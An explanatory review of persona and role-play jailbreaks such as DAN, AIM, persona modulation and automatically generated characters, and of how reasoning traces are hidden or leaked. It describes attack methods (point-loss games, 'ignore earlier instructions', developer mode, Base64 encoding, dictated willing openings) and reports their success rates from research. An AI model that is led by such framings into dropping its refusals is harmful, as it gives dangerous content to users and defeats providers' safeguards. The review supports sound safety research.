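# Jailbreak prompts that ask a model to imagine an unrestricted AI, and the leaking of hidden reasoning

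## What these prompts ask for and how models decide to refuse

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something that its safety training, or its provider's other safeguards, should prevent. Many jailbreaks are written in ordinary English and need no technical skill. A large family of them asks the model to pretend, either by speaking as an AI without rules or by writing down what another, invented AI would think. People have shared such prompts since late 2022, and they raise two questions. The older one is whether the pretending produces dangerous material that somebody could use. The newer one is whether these prompts, or related weaknesses, expose the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, which is often hidden from the user.

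### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text. The resulting model continues documents well but is a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions from the web.

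A second round of training turns this into a chat model. Developers first train it on example conversations in which an assistant follows instructions. Then the model produces its own answers, people or other models rate them, and developers adjust it to make the better-rated kinds of answer more likely. Refusal training uses the same two steps to teach a model to decline harmful requests, with examples of such requests followed by refusals and ratings that reward declining. Because a model that refuses everything is useless, good refusal training also penalises refusing harmless requests.

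Refusal training makes the opening words of a refusal very likely after a request that resembles the harmful examples used in training. The model doesn't consult a list of forbidden topics, so saying that it "decides" to refuse is shorthand. A harmful request can therefore get an answer if it looks unlike any of those examples, and even a request that resembles them leaves some chance that the response will open differently.

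Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured that chance on Llama 2-7B, a small model Meta released in 2023. They used 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak added. None succeeded in the baseline run. When they sent each request 100 times, at the default randomness setting of a common program for running models, a fairly strict automatic grader counted half of the requests as answered at least once. That figure can't be applied to current models, which are far larger and have had much more safety training, though their output is also sampled from probabilities.

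Role-play comes from the same training. The text a model first trains on includes novels, film scripts, interviews and forum arguments, and to continue them well, the model has to write in the voice of whoever is speaking. Instruction training then rewards it for doing this on request. People use role-play to practise a language with a grumpy waiter, prepare for a debate or write a convincing villain. Developers cannot train this ability away without losing much of what people use chat models for. A harmful request framed as role-play therefore brings two trained habits into conflict, staying in character and declining, and the wording strongly influences which one the model follows.

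### Trace, summary and final answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, put the structure of its output in one line:

$$y = y_{\text{CoT}} \oplus y_{\text{ans}}$$

Here $y_{\text{CoT}}$ is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, $y_{\text{ans}}$ is the final answer meant for the user, and $\oplus$ joins the two end to end. In many open models, a pair of markers shows where the trace starts and ends. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, a manual page for software that runs such models, gives this format for the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The software looks for the closing marker and separates the text before it from the text after it. The same model generates the trace and the answer as the same kind of text, and only this marking convention distinguishes them.

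*Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek's guide for developers, includes a harmless example in which a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. In the trace, the model reasons that it needs tomorrow's date first and should then call the weather function. After both calls, it gives the forecast in its final answer and recommends a light jacket.

Many services add a third kind of text, the reasoning summary, which they show in place of the full trace. In an example from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary is a short paragraph about how simple the question is and whether to hint at the city's charm. The final answer is one sentence naming Paris. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation page for its Claude models, one model does the reasoning and another summarizes it. A user who sees only the summary cannot compare it with the full trace.

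According to Li and colleagues, safety training also puts much less pressure on the trace than on the answer, because developers mostly reward reasoning models for the accuracy and safety of the final answer. A model can therefore produce an unsafe trace before a safe answer.

In 2025 the same researchers wrote that almost all providers showed users the full trace. By late 2026 this was no longer true of the large American services. Anthropic's interface has no setting that returns the raw trace, and recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return a summary only if the developer asks for one. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and supplies summaries on request. Its guide describes GPT-5.5, but Vercel, which resells access to many models, documents the same summary option for the newer GPT-6 Astra. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series return only summaries.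 SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, last updated in November 2026, describes summaries for Grok 4.7 and a full trace that leaves the company's servers only in encrypted form.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and read every token it generates, whatever the developer's own website displays. DeepSeek returns the full reasoning of its V4 models in a field next to the answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the raw trace of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but adds that the company's hosted models will not offer this for now. The supply of open models keeps growing. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro,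 which it calls the largest open model in the world.

### The three framings, with a surprise party

Pretending was the dominant jailbreak method from early on. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, collected 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website and sorted them into ten patterns, though a prompt could fit several. They found some form of pretending in 97.44% of the prompts. They defined pretending as changing the setting of the conversation, for instance into a game, while still seeking an answer to a prohibited question.

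A harmless example makes the framings easier to tell apart. Suppose Omar and Maya's family shares an assistant. Omar has given it instructions, which Maya cannot see, saying that her surprise party is on Saturday at seven and that the assistant must not tell her. Maya suspects something.

An unrestricted-persona prompt asks the model to answer as an AI or a character that supposedly has no rules. Maya asks the assistant to play a butler who has never kept a secret, then asks him about Saturday. Liu and colleagues would classify this as "character role play".

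Maya could instead ask the assistant to think privately about everything it has on Saturday and reply only with the time she should be home. Even a one-word reply such as "seven" gives her useful information. This framing doesn't need a character or a story about missing rules. When it works, it does so by leaving no room for a refusal or caveat. If the model doesn't write a reasoning trace, there is no private text behind the reply, and the request changes only what the model prints.

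In an imagined-model request, the user asks for the thoughts or output of a fictional model. For example, Maya asks for a short story that includes the inner notes of PartyBot, an invented assistant that is planning her weekend. The closest of the ten jailbreak patterns from 2023 is probably "superior model", where a prompt appeals to the outputs of a supposedly more capable system.

PartyBot's notes are fiction that the assistant wrote as part of its final answer, though they may look like its hidden reasoning. They might mention the real party, since Omar's instructions are in the model's context, but they might equally mention a trip to the dentist. Either way, they are poor evidence of what is in the assistant's own reasoning trace.

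### Unsafe content and leaked reasoning are separate harms

If the butler announces a party at seven, the butler has revealed the secret. The secret represents unsafe content, which safety training should keep out of the output. The assistant's real reasoning trace may never have left the provider's servers, in which case no hidden reasoning has leaked.

Leaked reasoning can also be harmless in content. Suppose Maya asks for a lasagne recipe for eight people and, because of a fault in the service, also receives the model's raw reasoning trace, in which it calculates the quantities and reconsiders the oven temperature. The provider still meant to hide that reasoning, and a competitor who gathered enough of it could use it for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another.

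Sometimes the same text causes both kinds of harm. In its final answer, the model politely declines to discuss Saturday, but its trace, which Maya can read because of the same fault, begins by mentioning the party and the need to keep quiet about it. A trace-only leak is sensitive content that appears in the trace but not in the answer. These leaks can also happen without a fault on a service that displays traces by design.

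The two problems need different fixes. Training the assistant to guard Omar's secret more firmly would not protect the lasagne trace, and securing the trace better would not stop the butler from talking.

### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as having worked. What counts as an attempt varies. In a common version, which Nguyen and colleagues write out, a researcher takes $n$ harmful requests, allows up to $K$ responses to each, and counts a request as a success if any one of its responses passes:

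$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big]$$

Here $q_i$ is the request, $y_{it}$ is the response on try $t$, and $K_i$ is the number of tries made, at most $K$. $J$ is the grader, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rate depends on the number of tries as well as on the attack. If tries are independent and each works with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack that works one time in a hundred therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

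The choice of grader can matter even more. The oldest kind searches the response for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and graded them in several ways. One attack translated the harmful request into a language rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under phrase matching, but in only 4 (2.7%) under a grader that also scores how specific and convincing an answer is. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

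Graders also disagree about attacks that use fiction. The same study included DeepInception, which buries the request in layers of a science-fiction story. Its success rate was 66% under phrase matching and 37.3% under the stricter grader, while a third grader, a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, found no successes. Without human labels for the individual responses, we can't tell which of the three was most accurate.

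Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders against human labels. One of the two test sets held 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, to a mixture of attacks. None of the replies was a refusal, yet people judged only 73 of them to be successful jailbreaks. A grader that looks only for refusals would have counted nearly all 330 as successes. The more careful graders did much better, though their accuracy varied. The best, JADES, which breaks the harmful question into parts and scores each one, wrongly counted 3.9% of the failed replies as successes. About a third of the replies that JailbreakBench's grader called successful were failures according to the human labels.

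*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows how a grader that errs more often on one system than on another can distort the comparison between them. Suppose an attack truly works 10% of the time on each of two models, and the grader correctly identifies 90% of the successes on both. If it also counts 5% of the failed attacks on the first model as successes, the measured rate there is 13.5%. If it does the same with 20% of the failed attacks on the second, the measured rate is 27%, and the second model looks twice as vulnerable as the first. Persona prompts make this error more likely because a character who boasts at length about having no rules has not refused, but may not have given the user any useful information.

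## The "Do Anything Now" prompts of 2022 and 2023

The best-known unrestricted-persona prompt is "Do Anything Now", or DAN. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users began sharing ways around its refusals the same day. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025), a paper on automated attacks, cites a 2022 Reddit post called "DAN is my new friend". Over the next twelve months, hundreds of people copied, renamed and rewrote prompts of this kind. Researchers collected the prompts and tested them on the models available at the time. Those models are now about three years old or more, so the success rates are out of date, but one explanation of why the prompts worked is still in use.

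### What the prompts had in common

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 and grouped them by similar wording into 131 families, most of them tiny. The oldest large family contains the original DAN prompt and its near copies.

These prompts give the model a named alter ego and explain at length how it differs from ChatGPT. The character has broken free of the usual limits, does not have to follow OpenAI's rules and must not refuse. The most typical version adds a game in which the character loses points for each refusal and earns them for each answer. It also tells the model to make up any information it lacks. A model that obeys may therefore give a confident but false answer, which is one reason researchers later built stricter tests such as StrongREJECT.

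Later families kept these elements and added more. Prompts in a family the researchers call "Advanced" average 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the DAN family. They tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, claim it is running in a special developer mode, and suggest its knowledge is out of date. Some other families set up two characters, one who gives the normal reply and one who always gives the opposite one. Others place the conversation in a fictional world.

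### How they spread and changed

DAN first appears in the data of Shen and colleagues on 8 January 2023, in a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. It may be older, since the prompts they extracted from the main ChatGPT forum start only in February. Variants reached other forums and Discord servers about a month after the January post. Websites that collect prompts tended to come last, on average 23 days behind Reddit or Discord, but from September 2023 they supplied at least three quarters of the jailbreak prompts in the data.

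Most of the people involved were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts, 632 did so only once. A small group of 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days, and the busiest of them shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. Some Discord users asked others not to repost prompts in public, to avoid detection.

Users often rewrote DAN because OpenAI had blocked earlier versions. Liu and colleagues tested four numbered versions on their 40 prohibited questions, five times each. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197, and DAN 9.0 in all 200. They say the oldest version scored low because OpenAI had come to know these patterns and had started to ban them. The totals understate the effect because ten of the 40 questions, on political campaigning and government decisions, got an answer in every jailbreak attempt in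 the study (and, on GPT-4, without any jailbreak). Without those ten questions, DAN 5.0 succeeded in only 43 of 150 attempts.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on the website Jailbreak Chat to simulate which prompts people would have picked on a given day. In the simulation, one prompt after another becomes dominant. Votes only approximate use, but the pattern fits the forum data, where the DAN family stops spreading after October 2023. Shen and colleagues think OpenAI's continued patching may explain why the spread stopped.

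### Success rates, and how long they lasted

Shen and colleagues started from 15,140 prompts on Reddit, Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They mostly relied on users' tags to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. To check the tags, three people labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

For the test, they took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families, 55 in all. They then had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time:

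- illegal activity, fraud, malware and privacy violations
- physical harm, economic harm, hate speech and pornography
- political lobbying and government decisions
- legal, financial and health advice

They left out child sexual abuse. They paired every prompt with every question five times, which made 107,250 samples, and ran the full set on six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and three small open models (ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna). A response counted as a success only if it answered the question. If the question asked how to build a botnet, describing what one is did not count.

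The average attack success rate was 68.5% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the best prompt reached 99.8% on GPT-3.5. Without any jailbreak, the rate on GPT-3.5 was already 41.0%, because the list of topics mixes dangerous requests with ones the model barely resisted. For example, it answered 96.7% of the lobbying questions when asked directly. The prompts made a large difference on illegal activity, where the rate rose from 5.3% to 51.7% on average and to 100% with the best prompt. For fraud, the rate rose from 0.7% to 63.2%.

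On some topics, the personas made answers less likely. The share of lobbying questions that GPT-3.5 answered fell to 89.6% with the prompts added, and one character with a sexual theme refused to write campaign emails because the task didn't fit its role. On PaLM 2, the average rose only from 52.8% to 55.5%. Dolly, which had little safety training, answered 85.7% of the questions without a jailbreak. Still, each of the six models had at least one prompt that worked more than 90% of the time.

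According to the paper's summary, one of the most effective prompts had stayed online for over 240 days, but that doesn't show how long it worked. The researchers also ran the same 55 prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, which gives better evidence of how long prompts kept working.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Average of the 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
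| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The prompts worked almost as well after the June update as before it, but mostly failed in November. By then the model had become stricter about the prompts but, as the first column shows, no stricter about the questions themselves. The November version even refused harmless questions, such as what one plus one is, when they were put into the prompts that had stopped working. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognises jailbreak prompts.

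A defence that recognises known prompts can miss reworded or unfamiliar ones. Small changes in wording brought the best success rate back up to 85.7%. Three prompts from the smaller families, which OpenAI may never have seen, still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

### How common were pretending and simulated AIs?

Liu and colleagues found pretending in nearly all of their prompts, and it was the only method in more than three quarters of them. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts a larger set of 448 prompts into different categories. The largest, with 218 prompts (49%), is "virtual AI simulation", in which the user asks the model to simulate another AI, or a version of itself with higher privileges or opposite behaviour. Another 141 prompts (31%) are role play with human characters or imagined scenarios. The rest disguise the purpose of the request, dictate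 the format of the response or mix several strategies.

The two sets of percentages are compatible. Liu and colleagues used overlapping categories and counted an appeal to a superior model as "privilege escalation", which they found in 18% of prompts, usually together with pretending. Yu and colleagues gave each prompt one category and put superior models under simulation. They also kept every version of much-copied prompts such as DAN, so their 49% reflects both the number of separate ideas and how often people rewrote these prompts.

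The success rates are much further apart. Liu and colleagues give 87.2% as the average for GPT-4, but by their own counts that is the rate for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4's was 74.6%. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4's rate was 29.0%. Excluding the two topics that the model never refused, GPT-4's rates were about 66% with a jailbreak and 5% without.

Yu and colleagues got far lower numbers on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. They wrote 161 harmful requests, collected five responses to each combination of prompt and request that they sampled, and had people score each response from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer. Their success rate is the share of responses that scored above 0. It was 27% for simulated AIs, 24% for role play and 29% for mixed strategies. This is a lenient standard, since a response with no useful information still counts. They also calculated what they call expected maximum harmfulness:

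$$\text{EMH}(p, Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \max_i s_q^i$$

Here $p$ is the jailbreak prompt, $Q$ is the set of requests, and $s_q^i$ is the score of the $i$-th response to request $q$. The formula takes the worst of the five responses to each request and averages the results. Simulated AIs scored 0.91 out of 3. The scores vary so widely around this average that they must include many flat refusals and some detailed answers.

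It is unclear why one team found 87% and another 27%. The requests differed, the models may have changed between the tests, and Yu and colleagues included many old prompts that OpenAI had had time to block. Both teams found that GPT-4 resisted better than GPT-3.5. In the Yu study, success rates varied much less between categories than between individual prompts. Four prompts had success rates above 50% across all three models, and one of them used a simulated AI.

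### Ninety-two people try to get a fake news story

Yu and colleagues also watched people write jailbreaks. They recruited 92 participants who had used ChatGPT before, half of whom rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking as low. Everyone was asked to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible, with no limit on attempts. Half of the low-knowledge group and half of the rest could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

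Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the story, which never worked. Many then told the model to ignore its restrictions, which also failed. But a good number eventually succeeded, often by inventing a role play or cover story themselves. Some presented the request as a way to protect people from harm, an approach the researchers had not seen in the online prompts, and everyone who tried it got a detailed response at least once. Among the self-described experts, 41 of 46 borrowed from existing prompts, including names such as DAN. The experts scored higher overall than the novices, some of whom never got past a refusal.

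Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to people's best scores, though with 46 people in each group the study could have missed a modest effect. The study supports the view that jailbreaking GPT-3.5 took little expertise. It is weaker evidence about dangerous requests, because everyone had the same fairly mild task, on misinformation, the topic where the researchers' collected prompts had also worked best. The same team then had a model rewrite failed prompts automatically, an early step towards machine-written personas.

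### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and most later work on jailbreaks starts from them.

Competing objectives arise because a model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals usually agree, but a jailbreak can make them conflict by making refusal look like a failure to continue the text plausibly or to follow instructions. Maya's butler from the surprise-party example works this way, because a butler who has never kept a secret can't keep this one without breaking character.

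Wei and colleagues tested the idea with simple attacks on 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in safety testing. One attack told the model to start its response with a cheerful, willing opening. It worked on 22% of the requests to GPT-4, but only 6% when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting. The willing opening matters because refusals rarely follow an enthusiastic yes in the text a model learned from. A second attack told the model not to use the usual wording of refusals and worked 25% of the time. It never worked when the rules were reversed to encourage apologies and caveats.

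Mismatched generalization happens when safety training doesn't cover everything a model can do. A model picks up a huge range of abilities from its first round of training, while safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of examples. Suppose Maya writes her question about Saturday in a code. If the assistant can read the code but has only practised keeping secrets in plain English, it may answer without treating the question as one about a secret. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Requests that were written in Base64 and asked for a Base64 answer succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4. They succeeded 3% of the time on the weaker GPT-3.5, mostly because it couldn't understand them.

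An unrestricted persona mainly exploits competing objectives. Wei and colleagues argue that DAN's dense character instructions draw on the model's training to follow instructions, while the requirement that each reply open with the character's name draws on its training to continue text. Once a reply has opened in DAN's voice, the model is most likely to continue in that voice.

Two other results fit this reading. In the first, Yu and colleagues altered parts of AIM, the strongest of their four standout prompts, which casts the model as an amoral adviser. Renaming the adviser made little difference, but removing either the description of its character or the ban on refusing cut the success rate by almost half. The test covered only one prompt and one type of request, but it suggests that the instructions mattered far more than the particular fiction around them.

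The second is that AIM worked less often on the larger model, succeeding on 97% of the 32 requests with GPT-3.5 and 75% with GPT-4. Base64 showed the opposite pattern. Adopting a persona requires no unusual ability, so a weaker model is no safer from this attack. But GPT-4 had also had more safety training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and training.

Mismatched generalization helps more to explain what happened after providers reacted, because their defences covered the attacks that people had anticipated but missed others. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Of the four popular persona prompts that Wei and colleagues tried on it, three, including AIM, never worked, and the fourth worked on 9% of requests. The training was so broad that Claude refused even a harmless request when it came inside one of these prompts. Yet for each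 of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack in the study succeeded. The November version of GPT-3.5 had a similar gap even among persona prompts, blocking known personas but missing reworded ones.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve either problem. Developers commonly penalise a model during safety training for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, so the conflict between objectives is part of the training. Safety training also has to cover each new ability. They argued that safeguards need to be as capable as the model they protect, because a filter that can't decode Base64 won't stop a request written in it.

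They could only test commercial models from the outside, and the account remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis but notes that the specific reasons for these failures are still poorly understood. Researchers still use it, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on mismatched generalization to test whether techniques that a model resists individually succeed when combined.

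### The old prompts on newer models

Some of the prompts from 2023 still work on open-weight models. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 such models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss. AIM was among the three most effective on average, three years after Wei and colleagues tested it. The best prompt succeeded 73% of the time across the models, compared with 44% when no jailbreak was used. The rate without a jailbreak was high partly because almost half of the test requests used technical jargon that made their purpose harder to recognise.

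Results varied widely around the average. On gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models in the test, the prompt that did best overall succeeded only 6% of the time. Other prompts in the collection did better on that model, and a program that learned by trial and error which ones to use reached 49%. A model that resists the most famous jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to obscure ones, as GPT-3.5 was in November 2023.

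*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives results for a test with 400 prompts that cover 13 jailbreak methods. The models it compares refused between 55% and 91% of these prompts. The model that refused 91% responded properly to only 5.7% of the harmless prompts in another test, which makes its refusal rate less impressive. The next best model refused 86% and responded properly to 92% of the harmless prompts.

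These prompts have also become standard test material. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses DAN prompts to evaluate safety training, and *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) still uses the collection that Shen and colleagues published. Developers can therefore train against these prompts, and a model may score well partly because it has already seen them or similar ones.

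Comparable figures for today's leading commercial models are hard to find. Shukla and colleagues left such models out of their main experiment because of the cost. In a small trial on a 2025 version of Grok, prompts chosen through practice runs on a Llama model succeeded 21% of the time, and the rate varied with the settings and the time of day. Commercial services also screen what users send, so an outsider who sees a refusal often can't tell whether the model or a filter blocked the request.

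## Personas written automatically by other models

DAN was a single character used for every request, so a provider could collect its variants and block them. From 2023, researchers also had one language model invent a new character for each request to another model. If Maya used a model this way to find out when the party starts, it might suggest that the family assistant play a caterer going over the day's deliveries. For the guest list, it might suggest a doorman. A filter trained to recognise the indiscreet butler would probably miss both.

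Characters like these also lack the features that made DAN easy to spot, since they don't have to claim to have no rules, mention OpenAI or lose points for refusing. They still create the conflict that Wei and colleagues described between staying in character and refusing, but the prompt that triggers it may have been written a minute earlier and may never be used again.

### Persona modulation

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, drew up 43 categories of content that providers prohibited, from sexism to malware. For each category, GPT-4 wrote a question, five characters likely to answer it and three prompts per character. The researchers collected three replies to each prompt, or 1,935 per model. They attacked GPT-4 first, then reused the prompts on Anthropic's Claude 2 and the open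 model Vicuna-33B. Generating the 45 replies for each category cost less than $3 and took under ten minutes.

With personas, the share of harmful replies rose from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 0.23% to 35.92% on Vicuna and from 1.40% to 61.03% on Claude 2. The paper describes the change on GPT-4 as a 185-fold increase, but that multiple depends on a baseline of just two harmful replies, which is 0.23% of the 860 collected without personas (20 per question).

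GPT-4 also judged whether each reply contained any harmful content related to the category. The researchers labelled 300 replies by hand and found that 91% of those GPT-4 flagged were harmful, but that it missed about a third of the harmful ones. They therefore treat their rates as a lower bound.

That is reasonable for harmful text in this broad sense, but it is weak evidence of practical help. The questions were often mild because GPT-4's safeguards prevented it from writing explicit ones. For the category on advocating genocide, it produced a question about population control. Averaged over the three models, the personas worked best on xenophobia (96%) and did poorly on malware (10%) and theft (3%). Much of what they produced was bigoted opinion, which is harmful but doesn't teach anyone how to do anything. Even some of the published examples contain little detail. One GPT-4 reply, under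 advice on illegal activities, mentions blackmail and misinformation in general terms and ends by warning that such methods are unethical.

The attack became more dangerous when a person adjusted the personas and kept the conversation going. Shah and colleagues print redacted examples in which GPT-4 gives detailed help with making drugs and bombs. They estimate that each attack of this kind took 10 to 30 minutes, compared with one to four hours when a person did everything by hand.

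The original prompts seem to have become less effective. In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023), Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues report that they couldn't reproduce the attack because the model kept flagging the prompts as policy violations. Researchers still use the characters as test material, for instance in *The Assistant Axis* (2026).

### Characters with a life story

Collu and colleagues replaced the short character description with a long biography, usually written by the model under attack. A biography of a ruthless mercenary, for example, can describe a career and flaws without mentioning AI or rules. The researchers then talked to the model as if it were the person described.

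The researchers took 40 prohibited questions from Shen and colleagues' published collection, ten each on physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud. Asked directly, GPT-3.5-turbo answered one, with a warning, and Gemini-1.5-flash answered none. With the biographies, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38 and Gemini all 40. Sometimes a made-up name, which a filter can hardly block, was enough. Given only a sinister-sounding name that a model had earlier invented for a villain, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 27 questions, 10 of them with a warning or an expression of concern. With an ordinary name, it answered five, all with warnings.

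In later work, the same team automated the attack and ran it on newer models. It succeeded on 39 of the 40 questions with GPT-4o-mini and on all 40 with GPT-4.1-mini. This scoring favors the attack, since each question got up to 20 attempts and one success was enough. The team also tried two questions each on Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek V3, and each model answered both.

The automatic grader agreed with the researchers on 97 of 100 replies. Its scale had three levels: refusal, answer with a warning, and answer without one. A top score means the model gave apparently dangerous information without a warning. It doesn't show that the information was correct or detailed enough to use, and the researchers note that some replies stayed general until they asked for more.

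### Fewer refusals, but not much more harm

In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues looked for a single character that would weaken refusals to any request. They started with 35 descriptions of people from novels and films, stripped of names and background, and had a language model blend and rewrite them over 40 rounds. After each round, they kept the 35 versions that produced the fewest refusals.

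They tested the winners on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. On GPT-4o-mini, the best persona cut refusals from 98.7% to 1.3%, but the share of replies that a grader judged harmful rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%, a difference of one reply in 520. With the persona, the model rarely refused openly but still usually avoided the harmful content.

The researchers also tried the personas on models they had not used to develop them:

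| Model tested | Model used to develop the persona | Refusals, without and with persona | Harmful replies, without and with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 98.7% → 1.3% | 4.8% → 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 99.2% → 1.5% | 3.7% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o-mini | 99.6% → 24.6% | 0.2% → 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 98.7% → 62.7% | 1.9% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | 99.6% → 87.5% | 4.6% → 5.6% |

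The drop in refusals carried over almost completely between the two OpenAI models, partly to Qwen and DeepSeek, and only weakly to Llama. Harmful replies became clearly more common only on Qwen. All five models are from 2024, so the figures are outdated.

The effect didn't depend on exact wording. When GPT-4o paraphrased the personas, refusals recovered only to about 30% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on GPT-4o. A line telling the model not to adopt a bad persona brought refusals back to 48.5% on GPT-4o but only to 5.0% on GPT-4o-mini.

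Another experiment gives more reason not to judge a persona's harmfulness by its refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-4o-mini, this time keeping the personas that led to the most harmful replies. They then compared the best persona from each search on 1,200 prompts from another collection, TrustLLM, which already contain jailbreaks. With the persona selected for few refusals, 3.4% of replies were refusals and 28.8% were harmful. With the persona selected for harm, both figures were higher, at 23.7% and 45.1%.

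Weakening a model's refusals does matter when an attacker combines the persona with another attack. An older attack that rewrites the request as a persuasive appeal got harmful replies from GPT-4o-mini to 48.1% of the AdvBench requests on its own, and to 68.1% with the persona added. But the average harmfulness of the replies, which the same grader rated from 1 to 5, rose only from 3.10 to 3.13. If a fifth of the replies had changed from harmless to moderately harmful and the rest had stayed the same, the average would have risen by about 0.4. The extra harmful replies may have been very mild, or the grader's two judgements may be inconsistent with each other. Neither judgement tests whether the instructions in a reply would work.

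In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) divided four role-play prompts into persona, scenario and task instructions, and tried every combination on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. A part with a small effect by itself could become influential once the others were present, which helps explain why a persona that does little alone can have a large effect when combined with them.

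The researchers also measured activity inside the models. In successful attacks, the difference in activity between a harmful request and its harmless counterpart stayed strong while the model processed the request, then weakened where the reply starts. When the researchers reversed some of the internal changes that accompanied the role play, refusals returned. This suggests that role play weakens the influence of the request's harmfulness on the reply, rather than disguising the request.

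### Personas for the person asking

A persona can also describe the user. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming program, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. The program generates personas such as a curious student, a doctor or a criminal, rewords each harmful request as that person might put it, and then keeps refining the versions that come closest to working.

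The tests used 50 AdvBench requests against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the attacks, an existing search program without personas succeeded on 57.7% of the requests, and the new program, which uses personas, succeeded on 97.3%. The average number of working prompts per request rose from 0.72 to 2.98.

The personas explain only part of the higher success rate. The new program also gives the attacking model descriptions of tactics, which alone added 34.7 of the 39.6 percentage points. Personas mainly added variety, with about 1.4 more working prompts per request when the researchers tested them without the tactics. The program also runs six searches in parallel, which gives it more tries, about 90 queries per request compared with 56. Also, gpt-oss-120b graded its own replies. Its verdicts agreed with one human checker's at a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect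 agreement.

Prompts that worked on gpt-oss-120b often also got past two guard models, which are separate models that screen requests, even though the search for prompts had not used either guard. Llama Guard 3 missed between 66% and 96% of these prompts, depending on which model had written them, and Granite Guardian 3.3 missed between 64% and 87%.

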